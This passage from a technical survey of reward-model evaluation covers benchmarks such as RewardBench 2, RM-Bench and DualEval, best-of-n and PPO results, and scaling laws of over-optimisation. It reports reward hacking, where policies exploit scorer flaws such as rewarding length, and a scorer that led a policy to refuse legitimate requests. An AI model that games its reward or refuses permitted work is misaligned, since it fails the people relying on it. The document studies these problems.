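| Focus | 495 | Three responses answer a slightly different question | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are right and others are wrong | People |

For prompts with precise instructions, all four responses come from the same model. Otherwise the test might compare a poor response that follows the instruction with a good one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which one people should prefer.

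In the Safety domain, the right response is the one that declines, so a scorer that rated every refusal higher would do almost perfectly. A high Safety score therefore doesn't rule out the fault in Pragma-VL's single-score model, which led its policy to refuse legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.

Ties tests whether a scorer treats equally good answers alike. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", "red" and "green" should both score above "pink", and neither should score far above the other. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for red, 1.7 for green and 1.5 for pink. The scorer earns credit for ranking both right answers above the wrong one, but none for the gap, because green beats pink by only 0.2 while the two right answers differ by 0.3.

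### RewardBench 2 standings by domain

The table gives results, in percent, for some of the leading models. The Gemini and Claude models are general-purpose language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. LMUnit, from Contextual AI, is also a language-model judge, and the others are scorers.

| Model | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
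|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
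| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0 | 54.4 | 73.3 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 45.0 | 68.8 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 76.5 | 73.9 |

Accuracy can vary widely between tasks. The leading Skywork reward model averages 84.1% but picks the response that follows a precise instruction only 66.3% of the time, and no other model in the standings scores higher on this task. Developers can often avoid this weakness by using a program instead, since it can check many such instructions exactly.

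Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the leading Skywork scorer by 12 points on mathematics, probably because it can work through a problem before choosing, while a scorer has to detect the mistake in a single pass. But it trails the same scorer by 18 points on Focus. Malik and colleagues asked each judge to pick the best of four responses and also to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better. They warn that the companies' safety filters may have blocked some Safety prompts. All the Gemini and Claude judges here date from the first half of 2025, so current models may do better.

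The Factuality results suggest that a judge's performance depends heavily on what it is asked. While building the domain, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of four responses was most accurate and discarded the items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o's labels. Claude had therefore picked the right response on every remaining item, yet it scored only 73.3% in the rankings. Chance variation between runs could explain part of the drop, but a judge looking for the best response overall may also choose one with a factual error because it rates that response higher on other qualities.

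For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and compared, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models. Malik and colleagues think some of these may have been tuned to the first benchmark. If so, their scores on it overstate how well they judge new material.

### Changing the style or the language

RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts and varies style separately from content. A scorer that always preferred the more detailed response would get every "easy" pair right and every "hard" pair wrong, which averages 50%. The comparison that Chen and colleagues published with their RightDiff judge includes these results, in percent:

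| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| JudgeLRM, Qwen3 8B | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| RightDiff, Qwen3 8B | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |

ArmoRM adds attribute scores and a gate to an existing scorer. Much of its gain over that scorer on RewardBench came from the Reasoning category, where it got 97.3%. But on RM-Bench it got only 57.5% in mathematics and 53.1% in code. Much of its apparent skill at reasoning must therefore have depended on features of RewardBench's pairs that RM-Bench removes or reverses, most likely style.

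All four models score above 90% on Safety, but none reaches 66% on code. JudgeLRM, a generative judge, is strong on mathematics but scores barely above chance on chat. Zhu and colleagues report an overall score of 84.2% for the version of CAMEL that always reflects, which is higher than RightDiff's.

M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues published in 2024, also starts from RewardBench's prompts but translates them into other languages. If a scorer ranks a pair correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the subject of the question can't be the reason, though a translation error that makes the chosen response worse could be. The test also covers only part of what a developer of a multilingual model needs to know. A scorer can rank correct Indonesian answers above wrong ones without reflecting how formal Indonesian readers would like them to be, and only those readers' choices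 could test that.

### Predicting votes on Chatbot Arena

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues released in 2024, contains both kinds of test. One part uses people's choices from Chatbot Arena. The other uses correct and incorrect responses to questions from five benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding and science.

Malik and colleagues ran their 17 scorers on both PPE and RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the human votes had a correlation of 0.89 with the RewardBench 2 score, but this overstates how well the constructed test tracks human preference, because the team had deliberately trained three of the scorers on reversed labels. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores of the other fourteen gives about 0.46. These fourteen ranged from 49.8% to 72.6% on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on the votes. One scorer with 58.9% on RewardBench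 2 predicted 63.4% of the votes, while another with 68.5% predicted 61.8%.

RewardBench 2 is therefore useful for spotting a broken scorer, but much less useful for deciding which of two decent scorers better predicts what people choose. The comparison didn't include the leading scorers, so 63.5% is not necessarily the best possible result on PPE.

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent project by university researchers and Arena, the company behind the site. It tested whether two scorers agreed with the visitor on pairs where the visitor had picked a clear winner. One was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the other was Arena's own unreleased 32-billion-parameter model, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated with the formula in the next section.

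| Prompts | Pairs | Public scorer | Arena's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% (50–64) | 73.9% (68–80) |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% (63–79) | 87.5% (82–93) |
| Other specialist subjects | 200 | 65.5% (59–72) | 71.5% (65–78) |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% (55–65) | 74.2% (70–79) |

Disagreement between voters limits how accurate any scorer can be, but it can't explain the public scorer's 57.3% on coding, because Arena's model predicted 73.9% of the same votes. Arena's model probably benefits from having learned from similar voters and from its size. Skywork's curation favoured pairs with an objectively better answer, which would fit the public scorer's relatively good result in mathematics and its poor one on everyday requests, but not its result on coding.

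Both scorers do best in mathematics, perhaps because voters there more often choose the correct answer. If so, the high figures come from pairs where the preferred answer is also the correct one.

Li and colleagues also used each scorer to rank 18 language models by their responses to several hundred prompts. They compared each ranking with Arena's public leaderboards, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Arena's scorer reached 0.85 for coding, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.87 for other specialist subjects. The public scorer reached 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25 respectively. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over so many prompts, so the low correlations suggest that the public scorer consistently favours some models' responses for reasons that voters don't share.

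### How far chance can move an accuracy figure

A benchmark contains only a sample of the pairs a scorer might meet. If a scorer gets a share p of n independent pairs right, a 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The public scorer's 57.3% agreement with votes on 195 pairs of coding answers has a standard error of √(0.573 × 0.427 / 195), or 0.035. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.9 points on either side, and a 95% interval from about 50% to 64%. The scorer might therefore predict these votes little better than chance, or it might be right nearly two times in three. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take more than 1,000 pairs.

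The same calculation applies to RewardBench 2's smaller domains. With 160 prompts on precise instructions, the leading scorer's 66.3% has a range of about 59% to 74%, so its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 61.9%, could easily be luck. Gemini's 12-point lead over the same scorer in mathematics is unlikely to be luck, even with only 183 prompts.

When two scorers have judged the same pairs, overlapping intervals don't settle whether one is better, because only the pairs on which they disagree provide evidence of that. On the 200 pairs from other specialist subjects, Arena's scorer was right on 143 and the public one on 131. If they disagreed on 60 pairs, Arena's scorer was right on 36 of those and wrong on 24, which could well be chance. If they disagreed on only 20, it was right on 16 and wrong on 4, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Developers who publish a comparison should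 therefore report how often the scorers disagreed as well as the two totals.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or for prompts that differ from those a product's users will write.

### Scientists' judgements of research ideas

Arena's visitors judge answers on any subject, but Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked specialists to judge ideas in their own field. Language models proposed hypotheses for the research problem behind a recent paper, and scientists who wrote that paper rated five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

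The team paired ideas rated by the same scientist and held back 5,000 pairs for testing. They also trained their own reward models on the remaining ratings, starting from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the scientist.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49 | 53 | 55 |
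| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, as a judge | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| Trained on experts' ratings, biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Trained on experts' ratings, social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |

With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the Skywork scorer was slightly better than guessing on two questions and no better on novelty. Two of the judge's results are below 50%, which may be due to ties rather than a preference for the worse ideas. Language-model judges tended to give nearly every idea a similar mark, and a tie can't match the scientist's preference.

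The test is also harder than most. Bao and colleagues ranked each scientist's five ideas and kept only pairs of adjacent ideas, because the other comparisons follow from those. Adjacent ideas differ least, so a scorer would probably do better on pairs drawn at random.

Bao and colleagues cite a human agreement rate of 61% as a benchmark, but it comes from peer reviewers comparing 26,731 conference submissions, not from scientists rating these ideas. It measures agreement between different people, whereas the reward models had to predict how one scientist ranked two ideas. The models trained on experts' ratings scored above 61%, which doesn't establish that they judge research ideas better than a second scientist would. Testing that would require two scientists to rate the same ideas.

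The study also found that ideas resembling the scientists' own work got higher ratings for feasibility and probability but lower ones for novelty. A single score can't reflect both patterns, because it ranks any two ideas the same way for every question. The team's models return a separate score for each question, and training on all three together didn't reduce the accuracy of any score. The extra scores can't explain all of the models' lead over Skywork's scorer, because the models also learned from thousands of relevant expert ratings.

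### Writing and matters of style

Creative writing rarely has a correct answer, so a constructed test is hard to make. WritingPreferenceBench (Ying et al., 2025) instead tests subjective preferences in creative writing across cultures. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, object that it still applies one fixed standard, although readers want different things. Their benchmark, which borrows some of WritingPreferenceBench's prompts, tests whether a scorer changes its ranking when the request changes.

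For each starting prompt, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new prompt has two paraphrases. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets.

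Under this design, a scorer has to consider what the user asked for, as well as general quality, to get more than 50%. A scorer that always ranks the formal definition above the casual explanation is right about the legal request and wrong about the workshop, so it gets 50%.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 70.0%. It scored 73.1% on chat, 73.2% on safety, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. The reasoning responses were all correct and differed only in style. URM, a Llama-based model that predicts attribute scores, averaged 67.3%, while two Skywork scorers of about the same size, also built on Llama, averaged 68.0% and 64.7%. Predicting attribute scores therefore gave no obvious advantage in adapting to the request, although differences in training data could hide one.

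When the same Skywork scorer had to pick the best of all four responses, it succeeded 49.2% of the time. The best result, from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, was 49.3%. The Skywork scorer's accuracy on pairs from the same material was higher, at 70%, because picking the best of four requires getting three comparisons right for each prompt. If those comparisons were independent, it would get all three right only 34% of the time (0.70³). The actual figure is higher because its successes cluster on the same prompts. Accuracy at picking one response in four, which most of RewardBench 2 measures, is therefore not directly comparable with accuracy on pairs.

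Rewording the request often changed the ranking. The Skywork scorer put the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. The large Qwen3 model, which wrote out a complete ranking, did so in only 16%. But consistent scorers aren't necessarily accurate. A DPO policy used as a scorer was 59% consistent but only 55% accurate, and a scorer that ignored the prompt would be 100% consistent and 50% accurate.

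Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses and judged whether they matched. People inspected a random 20% of the sets, but no users took part. "Writing" here means writing in the requested style, so the 67.7% doesn't measure whether a scorer can recognise a good story. Zhou and Li acknowledge that scorers might rank differently on prompts and responses written by people.

### Preferences of individual users

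In RMGAP, the prompt gives clues to what the user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences that the prompt may not mention. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that also records each user's earlier questions and the points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response to cover those points and the rejected response to avoid them.

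Annotators rated both responses from 1 to 5. On the user's own criteria, chosen responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also got lower ratings for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the responses differ only on the user's criteria. On questions about society and culture, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for chosen responses and 4.30 for rejected ones. A scorer could therefore pick many of the right responses without knowing anything about the user.

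In the main test, Ma and colleagues gave the models only the question and the responses, so the scores show how far general judgement goes when users want different things. The best result was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It got 75.5% on society and culture and 72.4% on arts and entertainment. General judgement gets this far partly because many users want some of the same things.

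Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made the scorers less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. When the scorers were given the user's true criteria, their accuracy was nearly perfect. The hard part is apparently working out what a particular person wants, since scorers can apply the criteria well once they have them.

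Ma and colleagues say that their benchmark predicts how useful a scorer will be in practice. They used each of six scorers to select the best of 16 responses from a small policy and to train that policy with PPO. A language model then judged the results against each user's criteria. The benchmark's ranking of the scorers closely matched their ranking in use on a measure that gives most weight to the top places (0.92 for selection and 0.93 for training, where 1 is perfect), but the ordinary rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37. A random ranking of six scorers would produce correlations at least that high about a third of the time for selection and a quarter of the time for training. The benchmark did better than two earlier personalised test sets on all these measures, but six scorers are too few to support a strong claim.

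### Results by task

InstructGPT's reward models are among the few that can be compared with a human agreement rate for the same kind of data. Most of the other tests don't include how often people agree with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the reward model and how much from disagreement between people. The table lists the best figures from the comparisons above, but newer or unlisted models may do better.

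| Task | Test | Best figure | Guessing | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | RewardBench 2 | 87.2% | 25% | Constructed answer |
| Precise instructions | RewardBench 2 | 66.3% | 25% | Constructed answer |
| Correct mathematics | RewardBench 2 | 89.8% | 25% | Constructed answer |
| Content despite style | RM-Bench | 84.2% | 50% | Constructed answer |
| Requests to InstructGPT | Choices of labellers left out of training | 69.6% | 50% | 72.6% among training labellers |
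| General chat | PPE, Arena votes | 63.5%, leading scorers not included | 50% | Unknown |
| Everyday requests | DualEval, Arena votes | 74.2% | 50% | Unknown |
| Coding | DualEval, Arena votes | 73.9% | 50% | Unknown |
| Mathematics | DualEval, Arena votes | 87.5% | 50% | Unknown |
| Novelty of research ideas | Scientists' ratings, biology | 69% | 50% | 61%, but among reviewers of conference papers |
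| Style that suits the request | RMGAP, pairs | 70.0% | 50% | Constructed answer |
| Style that suits the request | RMGAP, best of four | 49.3% | 25% | Constructed answer |
| An individual user's criteria | Personalized RewardBench | 75.9%, in one of three subject areas | 50% | Constructed answer |

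## Using the score to select and train

Best-of-n sampling only needs a reward model to rank the best response first. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in proportion to the differences between scores, so those differences must also be large enough to learn from. As training changes the policy's responses, a reward model that ranked the early ones well may rank later ones poorly.

### Selecting the best of n responses

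Pairwise accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a scorer selects the best response. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. One scorer always ranks the best response first but orders the other 15 at random, so it gets about 56% of the pairs right. Another always ranks the eighth-best response first but orders the other 15 correctly, so it selects a worse response despite getting 94% of the pairs right. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that only perfect accuracy guarantees the best choice.

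Selection also moves the output away from the policy's usual responses. The KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of possible responses that score lower than a given response. That response is selected if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The formula above is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses. At n = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, and at n = 1,000 it gives only 5.9. The formula is accurate when the policy almost never repeats a response. If the policy gave the same response every time, selection would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

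Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models select responses. A supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The average quality of their picks correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Among the RewardBench 2 domains, factuality was the most predictive, and mathematics predicted results on both mathematics and coding tasks well.

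The correlation is weaker among good scorers, at about 0.65 for the fourteen with published results that the team had not deliberately made weak. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of scorer made little difference.

### Training policies with PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks before PPO. The last two columns of the table average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

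| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

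Among the nine matched scorers, the benchmark score made almost no difference to how well the trained policy performed. The scorer with a benchmark score of 68.5 produced a policy that reached 59.8, and the scorer with 49.8 produced one that reached 60.2. A policy trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data reached 60.3. The benchmark did identify very bad scorers, two of which left the policy no better or much worse than it started.

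The three scorers from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting from 16 responses, but they worked poorly for PPO. The top one raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. The team had built these scorers on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model as Tulu, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to hurt PPO. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

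The two scorers trained only on Skywork's pairs had the right lineage, but PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix. Scorers trained on both collections did well, so the Skywork pairs weren't the problem. The study included only five mismatched scorers, all about the same size, so it can't show how large the penalty would be in other settings.

For best-of-n sampling, a developer can reasonably use a high-scoring public reward model as it is. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise taking the data and settings behind a good reward model and using them to train a new one from the developer's own model. The results suggest that the new reward model's training data should also include prompts like those in the PPO run.

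### Why nearly equal scores slow training

Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, another property that accuracy doesn't measure. It is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to a prompt. It is low if the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy gives each of three responses a third of the time:

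| Response | True quality | Flat scorer | Spread-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

The flat scorer ranks every pair correctly, while the spread-out one gets B and C the wrong way round. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, one step changes each response's logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) by

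change = probability × (score − average score)

A's logit rises by 0.007 with the flat scorer and by 0.167 with the spread-out scorer. Average true quality starts at 0.500 and after one step reaches 0.502 with the flat scorer and 0.530 with the spread-out one, so the spread-out scorer improves the policy faster even though it is less accurate.

Multiplying the flat scores by 25 would solve the problem here. The problem is harder to solve if the same scorer gives −5 to gibberish that the policy almost never writes. The scores then vary widely over responses in general, so standardising them over a general set still leaves A, B and C almost level.

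Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all.

The main experiment used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several scorers. One scorer was perfectly accurate, with exactly ArmoRM's rankings but compressed scores, and it raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one imperfect scorer raised the gold score more than training on ArmoRM's own scores did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect scorers levelled off sooner, and the gold score could fall.

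Across the scorers, the gain in gold score after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a perfectly accurate scorer deliberately given low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance alone isn't enough, because a scorer's scores can vary widely and still rank responses in the wrong order. In a second experiment, training on the public scorer with the highest variance raised that scorer's own score the most, but the scorer was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policies.

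Flat scores may explain some of the PPO results with mismatched scorers, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance. The mismatched scorers built on Llama had selected well from the same policy's responses, so their rankings were good at the start. Those rankings may have become less reliable as training changed the responses.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models can be similarly accurate and still train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and their accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmark tasks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

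The judges differed in how often they chose the right response for the wrong reason. If a user describes a presentation that went badly, for example, a judge may correctly choose the sympathetic reply but cite its bullet points as the reason. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. They had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation covered them. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

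Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 74.7% × 0.41, or about 31%. Lai and colleagues report how strongly each measure correlates with the trained policies' results. The last two columns show the correlations recalculated from the six policies for which Lai and colleagues list average results. The policy that collapsed isn't among them.

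| Benchmark | Accuracy, reported | Fidelity, reported | Accuracy, six policies | Fidelity, six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of accuracy's apparent failure therefore seems to come from the RRM-32B run. Fidelity still does better with that run excluded, but six policies are too few to show how much better. However, that run was where a developer most needed a warning, and accuracy did not provide one.

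The team also trained judges by rewarding correct verdicts only when the reasons passed the check. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the resulting policy averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for ordinary verdict-only training. With 8-billion-parameter judges, it averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6. Verdict-only training increased the larger judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 1.4 points, but the share of its correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%.

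### The 2022 law of over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise against a score before quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy's output against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

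With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain over the starting policy followed

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the loss from over-optimisation. Both formulas rise and then fall, peaking at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. At n = 16, d is 1.35 and the gain is 0.99, or 79% of the maximum, so best-of-16 is far from over-optimisation with these values. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

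Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, a scorer may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the range where this was true.

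Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't raise it. Policy size mattered less, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

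The same KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than the other method, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be copied to the other.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, such as DPO. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. Gao's reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted well, so the results confirm the rise and fall but don't determine its exact shape. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the problem.

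Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the greatest possible gain in true quality is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds what the data can support, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the scorer's errors.

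The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, it should increase by about 1.2 to 2.3, a range that reflects the slight difference between Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds. For best-of-n, that means making n roughly three to ten times larger.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The returns to more data clearly diminish, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the trend persisted with a slightly looser fit. They tested selecting and reweighting sampled responses,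 but did not test human labels or a reinforcement learning run.

### Ways to limit over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. A penalty still helps a developer who can't check quality often enough to know when to stop.

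An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and averages the results, or takes the lowest score as a precaution. If three models give a response 3, 3 and −1, the average is 1.7 and the cautious score is −1. Averaging works only on errors that the models don't share. If each of k models has error variance v and any two have correlated errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

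v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. This is consistent with the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest another benefit, which they didn't test: if one model's scores are nearly flat on a policy's responses, another's may not be.

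A developer can also train several reward models from the same starting point and average their weights into one model, so that scoring a response takes one run instead of the several an ensemble needs. But errors that all the models share are likely to remain, and the developer can no longer use disagreement between them as a warning. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested ensembles or averaged weights.

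The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the scorer, as Anthropic did roughly every week. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [α − β·log(d/k)] = d(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, a single round gains 0.8, while five rounds add another 6.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. The extra 6.4 is far more than the best possible single-round gain of 1.8, so these assumptions are unlikely to hold for long. Gao and colleagues say that the calculation can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they didn't test it.

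Razin and colleagues measured the effect of training a scorer on labels for a policy's own responses, although they collected those labels only before training. A scorer trained entirely on such pairs was 66.0% accurate on the policy's responses, compared with 58.7% for one trained on UltraFeedback's responses, and its reward variance was twice as high. On UltraFeedback's own pairs, it was only 63.0% accurate, compared with 76.2% for the other scorer. A developer who used a fixed test set to choose between them would have picked the worse one for training this policy.

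### When the score rises and human ratings fall

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a reward that keeps rising while independent human ratings fall. The reward curve alone is not enough to detect it. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the reward rose just as steadily in the run that collapsed, and only the benchmark results showed the difference.

To check for this, a developer can save the policy at regular intervals and have people compare its responses with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which, on prompts held out from training. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a fall from 60% to 57% may be chance, while a steady decline over several checks probably isn't. The developer can then return to the saved version with the highest win rate.

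A second reward model can run the same check more often and at little cost, as the gold model did in SMORM's experiments. It should have different training data and preferably a different backbone, because a model with the same flaws as the first will also give higher scores to responses that exploit them. Its scores need checking against human ratings occasionally.

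## Biases a scorer learns, and how to find them

Training pushes a scorer to use any feature that predicts the labels, even one that had nothing to do with people's choices. If the longer response wins 65% of the pairs in a dataset, a scorer that used only length would fit the labels best by scoring the longer response 0.62 points higher. This is a reasonable guess on the training data, because longer answers often contain more information, but it fails when a policy learns to pad its answers.

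### Length

Later papers often cite *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal and colleagues (2023), for the link between length and reward. In the summarisation project, length accounted for about a third of one measured gain, but the share may be quite different for chat assistants.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scorers on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer, an incorrect answer, and a padded version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the padded ones 477. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a scorer should rank the padded version above the incorrect answer as often as it ranks the original correct answer above it.

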